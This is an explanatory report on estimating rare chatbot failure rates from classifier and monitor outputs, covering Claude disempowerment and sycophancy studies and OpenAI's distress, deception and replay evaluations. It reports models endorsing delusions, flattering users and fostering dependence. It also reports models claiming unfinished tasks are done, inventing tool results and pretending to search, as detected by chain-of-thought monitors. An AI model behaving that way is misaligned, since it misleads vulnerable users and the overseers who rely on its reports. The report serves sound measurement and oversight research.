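Checking flagged and unflagged conversations separately takes much less work. In the table's second row, the classifier flags 1,090 of a million conversations. People could read all 1,090 and find the 90 real cases, which would show that at least 90 of the million contain the failure.

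Finding the ten missed cases is harder, because they are scattered among 998,910 unflagged conversations. If people read 3,000 of these at random and found no failures, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the classifier had missed fewer than about 1,000. They would have to read 30,000, and still find none, to lower that limit to about 100.

Pinterest's existing safety models give each post a risk score, and Dobi and colleagues make such searches more efficient by picking high-scoring posts more often. They then weight each post to cancel out this preference, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts for a tenth as much. At the same cost, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts. A company could use the same method to choose which unflagged conversations people read, provided every conversation had some chance of being picked.

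Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine human and model labels. The model labels every conversation in the sample, and people label a random subset. The analyst then corrects the model's overall rate by the difference between the model's rate and the human rate in the subset. In a subset of 100,000 conversations, suppose the model flags 109 and people find 10 real cases. The model's rate there is 0.099 percentage points too high. If its overall rate is also 0.109%, the corrected rate is 0.010%.

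This method needs no separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity, but the basic version works badly here because the number of false flags in the subset would vary enough by chance to obscure the ten real cases. A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. Even with the best possible weight, a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%. At 99.99%, the reduction would be about 43%.

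The savings can be larger for common failures. In one experiment in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labelled failures with 82% accuracy. Prediction-powered inference used about 70% fewer correct labels than another method but needed 8,943 test sessions, compared with 6,291 for the other method. With perfect labels, 3,045 sessions would have been enough.

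Recent papers disagree about which correction to prefer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. Fiedler cites this result and also found that PPI++ works better with a poor judge. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when failures are more common in the labelled conversations than in the rest, as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in both. Prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer in that case.

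The choice therefore depends on where the labelled conversations come from. If people can label a random sample of the traffic, PPI++ seems better. If they can only label conversations from somewhere else, Rogan–Gladen may work, but PPI++ mostly won't.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model judge, and assumes limits on how bad the judge can be. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate is below some maximum, and raises the maximum to allow for the judge's mistakes. To test for a true rate below one in 10,000 with the classifier above, a company would check whether the reported rate was below 0.109%. The classifier would report a rate of 0.100% even for a chatbot that never failed, so the test would need a lot of data and a very accurate figure for specificity.

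### When nobody may read the conversations

All these corrections require people to read conversations, which Clio is designed to avoid. Pinterest can send a random sample of posts to human reviewers every day, and Dobi and colleagues insist on using that sample to measure the model's errors. They warn that labelled examples collected for convenience give misleading error rates. Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations to test Clio in 2024, but the outside researchers in the 2026 pilot could not read any of Claude users' conversations.

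The conversations that most need checking are also among the most private. Checking the 1,090 flagged conversations in the earlier example would mean reading messages from 90 people whose delusions a chatbot had endorsed and from 1,000 others whose conversations looked similar.

Researchers can instead use conversations that people have agreed to share. For the 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic first tested its questions on WildChat and revised them until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. It then used conversations from Claude users who had opted in to sharing data, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. Three people labelled 11 conversations and settled their disagreements, then labelled 100 conversations independently.

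Claude agreed with the human labels in 84.3% of cases on the type of emotional conversation, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% on whether the user mainly wanted a piece of writing. The pushback figure is especially relevant because it concerns the model's behaviour rather than only the topic. That level of agreement is good enough for comparing common behaviours, but it is almost no evidence of how accurately Claude detects rare ones. Even if Claude had made no mistakes on 100 conversations without a failure, its false positive rate could still have been as high as 3%, which is 300 times the rate of a failure that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations.

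A larger pool of shared conversations would help. The company could run the classifier on a million of them and have people read only those it flagged. Since nearly all of the million would contain no failure, dividing the number of false flags by a million would give a good estimate of the false positive rate. Sensitivity is harder to measure because someone still has to find the failures the classifier missed.

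More seriously, people who share their conversations may not be typical. Someone who presses the feedback button may have just seen an obvious failure. Obvious failures are easier to detect than subtle ones, so the classifier would look more sensitive than it is. The mix of people who give feedback can also change. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowering conversations became more common in feedback data over a year, but they warned that a change in who was giving feedback might explain the increase.

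The correction can be badly wrong if the shared conversations differ even modestly in topic from ordinary traffic. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of conversations about fiction, because fictional characters can also have delusions, and 0.05% of all others. If fiction makes up 5% of ordinary traffic, the overall false positive rate is about 0.15%. If it makes up only 2% of the shared conversations, their false positive rate is about 0.09%. A company that used the lower figure to correct its count would report about 7.5 failures per 10,000 conversations when the true rate was 1 per 10,000.

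The company could fix this problem by measuring the false positive rate separately for fiction and everything else, and weighting the two rates by their shares of ordinary traffic. Clio can supply those shares without anyone reading the conversations. Edwards and colleagues used a similar method to account for the 19 women in the HIV survey who had refused a test. They gave more weight to tested women who resembled the refusers in age, education and other ways, which raised the estimated prevalence only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

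Weighting corrects only for differences that someone has measured. If people with severe delusions are less willing to share their conversations, and the classifier makes different mistakes on those conversations, weighting by topic will not remove the error.

Where no suitable labels exist, Edwards and colleagues suggest calculating the true rate for a range of plausible error rates. For a reported rate of 0.109% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate would be 0.121% if the specificity were perfect, 0.066% if it were 99.95%, and 0.010% if it were 99.90%. The specificity cannot be below about 99.89%, because the classifier would then have produced more false flags than total flags. With 90% sensitivity and an unknown specificity, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.121%, and it could be higher if the sensitivity is also unknown.

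## Rates measured in Claude conversations: the 2026 disempowerment study

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published the fullest attempt yet to count harmful model behaviour with Clio. They estimated how often conversations with Claude could "disempower" the user, and presented the study later that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. One of the behaviours they counted is similar to the delusion example in the earlier sections.

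### What the study counted

The study defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone into one of these states.

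Anthropic illustrates the three kinds of distortion with a user who asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude says yes after hearing only one side, the user's beliefs may become less accurate, which is reality distortion. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace the user's own values, which is value judgment distortion. Action distortion occurs if Claude drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it unchanged.

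Each kind has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. The level of reality distortion depends on how often and how confidently the model confirms a doubtful belief, how much is at stake, and whether the user pushes back. In one example from the classifier's instructions, a user thinks a neighbour is spying through a smart TV. If the model says once that this is "absolutely possible" and recommends unplugging the set, the rating is moderate. In one of the severe examples, a user claims over more than 40 messages that their husband is poisoning them, and the model calls the concerns alarming and urges the user to leave immediately.

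But reality distortion is a much wider category than delusions. It also covers invented facts and overconfident claims about other people's thoughts, such as "She definitely wants you", so the rate of severe reality distortion does not measure how often Claude endorses delusions. Among the 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, the distortion was most often about other people's mental states.

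The other two kinds depend more on what the user does, so their rates measure how people use Claude as well as how often Claude fails. Value judgment distortion is severe when a user systematically lets the model decide what is right and wrong, and action distortion is severe when a user hands over many decisions across different parts of life. A user who asks eight times which car to buy is an example of mild value judgment distortion. Under the instructions, such persistence counts even if the model responds appropriately.

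### From 1.5 million conversations to a rate

The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 62% of conversations that week used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, with instructions to keep any it was unsure about. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation for the three kinds of distortion and for four "amplifying factors", such as emotional attachment to Claude and vulnerability. If a conversation had moderate or severe potential, Opus also checked for signs that the user had actually been disempowered. It then described the behaviour in each conversation, and the researchers clustered those descriptions. The published rates come from the classifier's ratings, and the clusters only show what the rated conversations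 were like.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | about 1,140 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 250 |

Mild cases were more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each kind.

One conversation can count under all three kinds, so adding the severe rates would overstate the total. According to the instructions given to Opus, value judgment and action distortion often occur together. Between 0.076% and about 0.14% of conversations had at least one severe rating, depending on the overlap.

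Rates varied greatly by subject. Sharma and colleagues reported moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, although a chart in Anthropic's announcement shows about 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. The overall rate therefore depends on what people use Claude for. It would fall if many more programmers signed up, even with no change in how Claude behaved.

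The rate for software is low partly because of the study's rules. The screener's instructions exclude "pure technical work", and the definition of reality distortion excludes incorrect code and wrong calculations. If Claude confidently told a programmer that a broken program worked, the study would not count it. One reader of the announcement asked why the researchers treated disempowerment in coding as harmless. Their definition partly answers this, because it counts the loss of a skill only if a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. For example, they do not consider it disempowering to lose the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS.

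Disempowerment potential was also more common where the amplifying factors were more severe. Sharma and colleagues take this as support for using the factors as warning signs. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, and their definitions overlap, so some of the correlation would appear even if the factors had no effect on anyone. For example, a user who tells Claude that its judgment is better than their own shows authority projection, an amplifying factor, and also meets a criterion for severe value judgment distortion.

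### Could false positives explain the 0.076%?

Another reader thought the rates of severe cases were so low that false positives alone might exceed them. The reader argued that people reading harmless conversations would probably misjudge more than one in 1,000 as deeply manipulative, especially when one side was asking for advice.

Opus read only the 110,233 conversations that passed the screener. If it made that mistake once in 1,000 conversations, it would have produced about 110 false flags, roughly a tenth of the 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion. For all 1,140 to be false flags, it would have to make the mistake about once in 100 conversations. If Opus had read all 1.5 million conversations, an error rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 1,500 false flags, more than the number of severe cases.

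The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears, but an error rate of one in 100 is still possible because the screener keeps the conversations that most resemble the failure, and those are the easiest to misjudge. The study's validation does not establish whether the error rate is that high.

For the main validation, Sharma and colleagues used 50 English-language conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They oversampled conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, because a random sample would have contained almost no severe ones. One person rated each conversation for the three kinds of distortion and the four amplifying factors, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating in 260 cases, differed by one level in 77, and differed by more in 13. The researchers summarise this as over 95% of ratings falling within one level of the human's.

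That measure is very easy to score well on. If Opus rates a moderate conversation as severe, its rating is still within one level, but the severe count goes up by one. A classifier that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except severe.

Mistakes at the boundary between moderate and severe matter because moderate cases are far more common than severe ones. Opus rated about 6,100 conversations as having moderate reality distortion potential. If people would rate that many as moderate, and Opus wrongly rated 10% of them as severe, it would add about 610 conversations to the severe count, more than half of the published severe total. Opus would also wrongly rate some severe conversations as moderate, but there are far fewer severe conversations to misrate.

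The validation sample is also too small to measure rare mistakes. Each kind of distortion had only 50 ratings, some of them for conversations that really were severe. Even if all 50 conversations had no severe distortion and Opus had rated them all correctly, its false positive rate could still have been about 6%, roughly 80 times the published rate.

The screener's result gives a rough estimate of a different error, which is how many cases the screener loses. Sharma and colleagues ran Haiku and Opus on 5,000 feedback conversations, and Haiku kept about 88% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for any kind of distortion or amplifying factor. This doesn't measure how many harmless conversations Opus rates as severe. Because Opus's ratings were treated as the correct answers, it also can't reveal cases that both models miss.

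A proper test would need many more labels. For false positives to make up no more than a tenth of the 0.076%, the false positive rate across all traffic would have to be at most about 0.0076%. By the rule of three, a classifier that makes no mistakes on n conversations has a true error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Since 3/0.000076 is about 39,500, people would have to label about 39,500 ordinary conversations as free of severe distortion, and the system would have to rate none of them severe.

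This test would take less work with conversations that had passed the screener. A tenth of the severe cases is about 114 conversations, or 0.1% of those that Opus read. People could therefore check about 2,900 harmless conversations that had passed the screener. If Opus rated none of them severe, that would support the same limit. Finding 2,900 would have been practical because the researchers had more than 560,000 feedback conversations for another part of the study, although feedback conversations may differ from the rest.

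The clusters are some evidence that many of the severe cases are real. Over roughly 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users in one cluster described being watched and persecuted, while Claude replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Harmless conversations seem unlikely to produce that description. But Opus had already rated the conversations it described, so the descriptions are not an independent check.

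Clustering exposed one kind of false positive. Sharma and colleagues examined 539 conversations that Opus had rated moderate or severe for authority projection, in which a user treats Claude as a superior. In many of them, the user had instead made Claude act as a servant. They acknowledge the mistake and warn that the study does not precisely estimate how common disempowerment is.

The warning seems right. The evidence supports the claim that severe reality distortion was uncommon in Claude conversations, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a rate of one in 1,300 from one in 3,000. The true rate could also be higher than the published rate of one in 1,300. If Haiku and Opus together caught only half of the cases and flagged nothing falsely, the true rate would be one in 650.

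### Signs that harm had occurred

A conversation can have disempowerment potential without harming anyone, so Sharma and colleagues also counted "actualized" cases, in which the transcript suggests that the user adopted a false belief or did something they regretted. In actualized reality distortion, users said things like "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In actualized action distortion, users sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

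The 0.048% quoted in the previous section is the rate of actualized reality distortion, or about 720 conversations. The rate of actualized action distortion was 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.016% to 0.021%. The researchers found no actualized value judgment distortion, but they had also found no examples on which to test the classifier for it.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because their method can detect harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation. A user who follows Claude's advice and regrets it a month later may never come back to say so, and one who has adopted a false belief may never realise it. Most users in the actualized reality distortion cases still held their beliefs when the conversation ended.

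This argument concerns only the cases the classifier missed. False positives raise the count, so 0.048% is a lower bound only if there are few false positives. The researchers adjusted these classifiers to give the right answers on a handful of real examples from feedback data. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many obvious mistakes during the search for those examples.

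The argument is some evidence against a very high error rate, but a much lower one could still matter. Opus checked for actualized harm only in conversations it had already rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. There were about 13,000 to 28,000 of these, depending on how much the kinds overlapped. Errors in 2.5% to 5.5% of them could account for all 720 cases of actualized reality distortion, and a handful of examples can't rule out an error rate that low.

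### Conversations the study could not connect or left out

Opus rated each transcript separately. Suppose a user brings up the signals from the television in twenty short conversations over a month, and Claude mildly agrees each time. The study might count twenty mild cases, although someone who read all twenty conversations together might see one severe case. For the same reason, the researchers can't convert their results into a share of users. The 1,140 severe cases could involve almost as many people, or a smaller number who talk to Claude constantly.

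Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. This assumes that its users and behaviour are like Claude's. The researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies, because models behave differently and attract different people.

The screener also removes conversations in which users try to jailbreak Claude, ask for dangerous material or harass people. Sharma and colleagues reason that a model should refuse to empower someone with harmful aims. Removing these conversations makes sense for a study of disempowerment, but it makes the results less useful to red-teamers. If testers used a jailbreak to make Claude endorse a delusion, they could not use the 0.076% to estimate how often real users succeed with the same trick. The study still includes the removed conversations in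 its total of 1.5 million, so it in effect counts them as free of disempowerment.

Roleplay also does not count as reality distortion if the user knows it is fiction. This should prevent many false positives, but Opus has to judge whether the user still knows. A user who starts a game about being watched and gradually comes to believe they are being watched would be hard to classify from the transcript alone.

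### Why the rising trend may not apply to all users

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so the researchers could not use them to measure how the rates changed over time. They instead used conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled 563,612 of these, about 43,000 from each month from October 2024 through October 2025 and fewer from November 2025.

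Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over this period, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Actualized reality distortion reached about 1% of the rated conversations by August and then partly declined. The 1% rate is about 20 times the rate in the December sample of ordinary traffic, but the comparison is rough because the dates and models differ.

The previous section mentioned a change in who gives feedback as one possible cause. Another is a change in what people give feedback about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 300 are complaints about broken code and 20 are disempowering. If a better model then reduces the code complaints to 100, the total falls to 800. The disempowering conversations would rise from 2% to 2.5% of the total, even though there were still 20 of them.

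The feedback does seem to have changed. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 76% to 84%. Software conversations became less common in the feedback, and personal subjects more common.

Disempowerment potential also rose within the subjects where it was most common, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole trend. A change in who gives feedback could explain the rise within subjects, for example if more vulnerable people began rating their conversations about relationships. Signs of vulnerability did increase substantially, but that could also mean that people had become more willing to talk about their problems.

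Claude may have contributed, since the rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, in May 2025. But Sharma and colleagues note that the rise was gradual, over several months, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. They do not attribute the trend to any one cause, and the data give no good way to choose between the explanations.

The ratings also show that a company can't rely on complaints to find this failure. For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They also rated actualized reality distortion more favourably than average, as one might expect from people who don't know they have been misled. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs of actualized value judgment or action distortion, which often included expressions of regret.

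### Other failure rates from Claude

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users too readily. Researchers sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives.

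Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was about twice as high when users pushed back as when they did not.

Sycophancy is much rarer as a share of all conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the 38,000 guidance conversations, which is about 3,400, or 0.5% of all 639,000 conversations. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the guidance conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of those, so sycophantic answers about relationships occurred in roughly 0.18% of all conversations. As in the earlier delusion example, the 25% is comparable to a red team's success rate, while the 0.18% is the prevalence.

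In December, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. That figure covers all conversations on those subjects, while the later 25% covers only requests for guidance. The studies also used different definitions and classifiers, so the higher figure does not show that Claude had become worse.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify sycophancy, and staff checked a small subset of its decisions on conversations that users had agreed to share. Sycophancy is common enough in these conversations that a 1% false positive rate would have little effect on the estimate, adding less than one percentage point to the 9%.

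Anthropic then tested whether newer models were less sycophantic. It gave a new model the first part of shared conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and graded what the model wrote next. Claude Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6.

This test is deliberately difficult, because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said before. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that sycophancy halved in ordinary use. In the OpenAI tests described in the first section, difficult prompts like these were a poor guide to changes in ordinary use.

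Failures at ordinary tasks are far more common than any of these. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic estimates that Claude succeeds at about 60% of tasks that would take less than an hour, 50% of those that would take around 3.5 hours, and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. These estimates are for requests sent through the API, which lets other software use Claude.

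Anthropic estimates that the success rate on Claude.ai would not fall below 50% until tasks were about 19 hours long. It attributes the difference to conversation, in which users can notice a mistake and ask Claude to try again. A task can therefore count as a success even if Claude failed several times first.

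## Rates measured in ChatGPT traffic and in adversarial tests

The disempowerment study counted things that Claude did, whereas OpenAI's best-known figures on ChatGPT count users who seem to be in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. OpenAI published them that October with an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model.

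| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The two suicide figures are also defined differently, since only the share of messages includes implicit signs.

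Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the shares into numbers of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% of messages is about 1.75 million a week, or roughly three for each of the 560,000. People who sent dozens of such messages in a week must therefore have been a small minority. (This assumes that OpenAI counted only users' messages, and rounding could move the average to anywhere from about 1.5 to 5.)

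These figures are based on what users write, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT replies badly. If a user writes that the neighbours are sending signals through the television, the message counts whether ChatGPT agrees or gently disagrees.

OpenAI separately used an automated grader to check the model's replies against OpenAI's guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of distress. In the mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 complied 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI also estimated how much rarer non-compliant replies had become in real traffic.

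| Area | Compliance in the difficult tests, before and after | Fall in non-compliant replies, difficult tests | Fall in non-compliant replies, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that error rates in these tests do not represent average traffic. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the August model's score of 27% does not mean that it mishandled 73% of users in distress. The tests can also exaggerate an improvement, because they leave out cases that the old model handled well, and the score would miss any of those cases that the update made worse.

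### Why the figures do not give a failure rate

As in the first section, prevalence depends on how common these messages are and how often the model replies badly to them. For psychosis and mania, OpenAI published how common the messages are (0.01%) but not how often the model replies badly. It said only that the rate of bad replies had fallen by 65%, so the new rate is 35% of an old rate that it did not publish.

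| Old rate of bad replies to these messages | New rate | Bad replies per million messages, after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 17.5% | 17.5 |
| 100% | 35% | 35 |

Every row fits OpenAI's figures equally well, and the last is 100 times the first. Applying the 8% failure rate from the deliberately difficult test would give eight per million, but the rate for ordinary messages from people in distress could be much lower.

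The maximum of 35 per million is itself uncertain, because the two published figures cover different conversations. The 0.01% covers possible emergencies, whereas the 65% applies to "challenging conversations" about mental health, a category OpenAI defines to include isolated delusions. OpenAI also counts any reply that does not *fully* comply with its guidelines and gives no breakdown by severity, so readers can't tell how many of these replies endorsed a delusion and how many had a smaller fault.

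OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reported that GPT-5's rate of "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies was more than 25% below that of GPT-4o, the previous default model. If the two measurements were comparable, the October model's rate would be at most about 26% of GPT-4o's, but this does not give an absolute rate because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's rate either.

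One advantage of reporting a relative fall is that it's still correct if a classifier misses half of the bad replies both before and after an update. But false positives can distort it. Suppose a classifier reports a fall from 10% to 3.5%, and three percentage points of both figures are false positives. The true rate then fell from 7% to 0.5%, a fall of 93% rather than the reported 65%.

### How reliable the detectors and the clinicians were

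OpenAI explains in a footnote that, as in testing for a rare disease, it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

The same problem affects the 0.01% estimate for messages. The true share is the flagged share multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity. It would be about 0.003% with a precision of 30% and a sensitivity of 90%, but 0.02% with a precision of 80% and a sensitivity of 40%. OpenAI did not publish the precision or sensitivity of these detectors, or say whether it had corrected its estimates for their errors. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

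Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another on whether a given reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Agreement of 71% to 77% between clinicians is low for a question with two answers. If 20% of replies were undesirable, two people who rated them at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time. If each reply has a correct rating and clinicians make mistakes independently, each clinician would have to be wrong about 13% to 18% of the time to produce the observed agreement. The grader marked only 8% of the updated model's mental health replies as failures, so clinicians could easily disagree about which replies belonged in that 8%.

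Judging by OpenAI's description, this method resembles Clio's categorical classifiers, because OpenAI defined the categories in advance. OpenAI did not disclose which model it used for detection, how many conversations it sampled, or whether it applied a minimum group size. It does not appear to have updated the shares of users since October 2025.

### The study of ordinary ChatGPT use

OpenAI has described its method in more detail for Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT use. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, passed the messages through a privacy filter, and ran five model-based classifiers on them, according to Grounding Page's *How People Are Using ChatGPT*.

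The researchers classified single messages but gave the model the ten messages before each one. This was a compromise, because a single message often lacks context and some people use ChatGPT in one very long conversation that jumps between subjects. The method avoids Clio's problem of assigning a whole conversation to one topic. However, if a delusion built up over forty messages, the classifier would receive only eleven of them at a time.

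To check the classifiers without reading ChatGPT users' messages, the researchers compared the classifiers' labels with people's judgements of messages from WildChat. Anthropic's pilot later used WildChat as a substitute too.

The study also used a data clean room, where analysts can run calculations without seeing individual records. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the minimum group size was 100 users, and the study left out business accounts, people under 18 and anyone not logged in.

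The method uses fixed categories rather than clusters, so it is similar to the part of Clio that suits counting. But the study's main results describe what users wanted, not how often ChatGPT failed to provide it.

### Deception in production-like traffic

OpenAI has published absolute rates for deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Its reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a monitoring model can compare this with the reply.

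OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in conversations representative of real traffic, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of replies from o3, an older reasoning model, and about 2.1% from a nearly final version of its successor, GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI does not say how many conversations it used.

OpenAI also tested both models in situations designed to provoke deception. When it removed the image from a question about an image, o3 was deceptive 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9%. The rates were 61% and 11% with broken browsing tools, and 47% and 17% on coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome. GPT-5 Thinking's rate was 64% to 90% lower than o3's in these tests, but only 56% lower in the production-like conversations. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on these three kinds of problems.

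On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. If both figures held in ordinary traffic, false positives and missed cases would nearly cancel, and the true rate of deception for GPT-5 Thinking would be about 2.0%.

But the monitor's precision on the internal set probably does not carry over to the production-like conversations. If half of the internal set was deceptive, the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest replies in it. In the production-like conversations it flagged only 2.1% of all replies, so its false positive rate there must have been far lower. Either the internal set's honest conversations were unusually hard to judge, or the deceptive share of the set was far from half. In both cases, readers can't work out how many of the 2.1% were false positives. If the sensitivity carries over, the true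 rate of deception could be anywhere from zero to about 2.5%.

The 2.1% also combines serious deception with minor cases. GPT-5 Thinking was worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required citations. But there were often no relevant sources to cite.

OpenAI again gave only relative figures for sycophancy in real traffic. In early trials with users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the default GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. An earlier test on messages resembling ordinary traffic had shown a similar drop of 64%, from a score of 0.145 to 0.052.

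### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The most informative failure rates from ChatGPT come from OpenAI's production evaluations, the replay method described in the first section. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking grade each of the unreleased model's replies for 20 kinds of failure. After the release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations to check their forecasts.

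The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All were with OpenAI's Thinking models and came from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
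|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting something as true despite reasoning that it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

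The first row is close to the delusion example used in the earlier sections, and it gives an actual prevalence of about one reply in 19,000. The researchers sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, so this rate represents roughly 36 cases, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 3.6 to 7.1 per 100,000. The GPT-5.2 rate represents only about seven cases, so the apparent rise from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000 could be chance.

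False positives could matter more. If the grader wrongly flagged one reply in 20,000, those errors would account for 5 of the 5.2 flagged replies per 100,000. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the graders and that the graders may be imperfect, but do not give a false positive rate.

The rate of 5.2 per 100,000, or 52 per million, is above the 35 per million that the October 2025 figures seemed to allow. The figures don't contradict each other, because GPT-5.4 Thinking is a different model, its category includes beliefs that fall short of an emergency, and OpenAI had rounded the 0.01%. For the same reasons, dividing 5.2 by the ten messages per 100,000 that showed signs of psychosis or mania would not give the share of such messages that ChatGPT mishandled.

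Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000. However, the forecasts were not always more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of 20 categories, and was no more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer in 8.

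The worst forecast was for the browser trick, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with what it had originally done. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI may therefore be able to remove much of the error with better engineering.

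The forecasts in the table differ slightly from those OpenAI had before the release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March and a revised set in April, after improving the replay system but before looking at the actual rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, estimates a rate of 9.6 per 100,000 for encouraging dependence, down from 16.2 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was more than three times that estimate. OpenAI had taken its estimates as a sign that very large increases in disallowed behaviour were unlikely.

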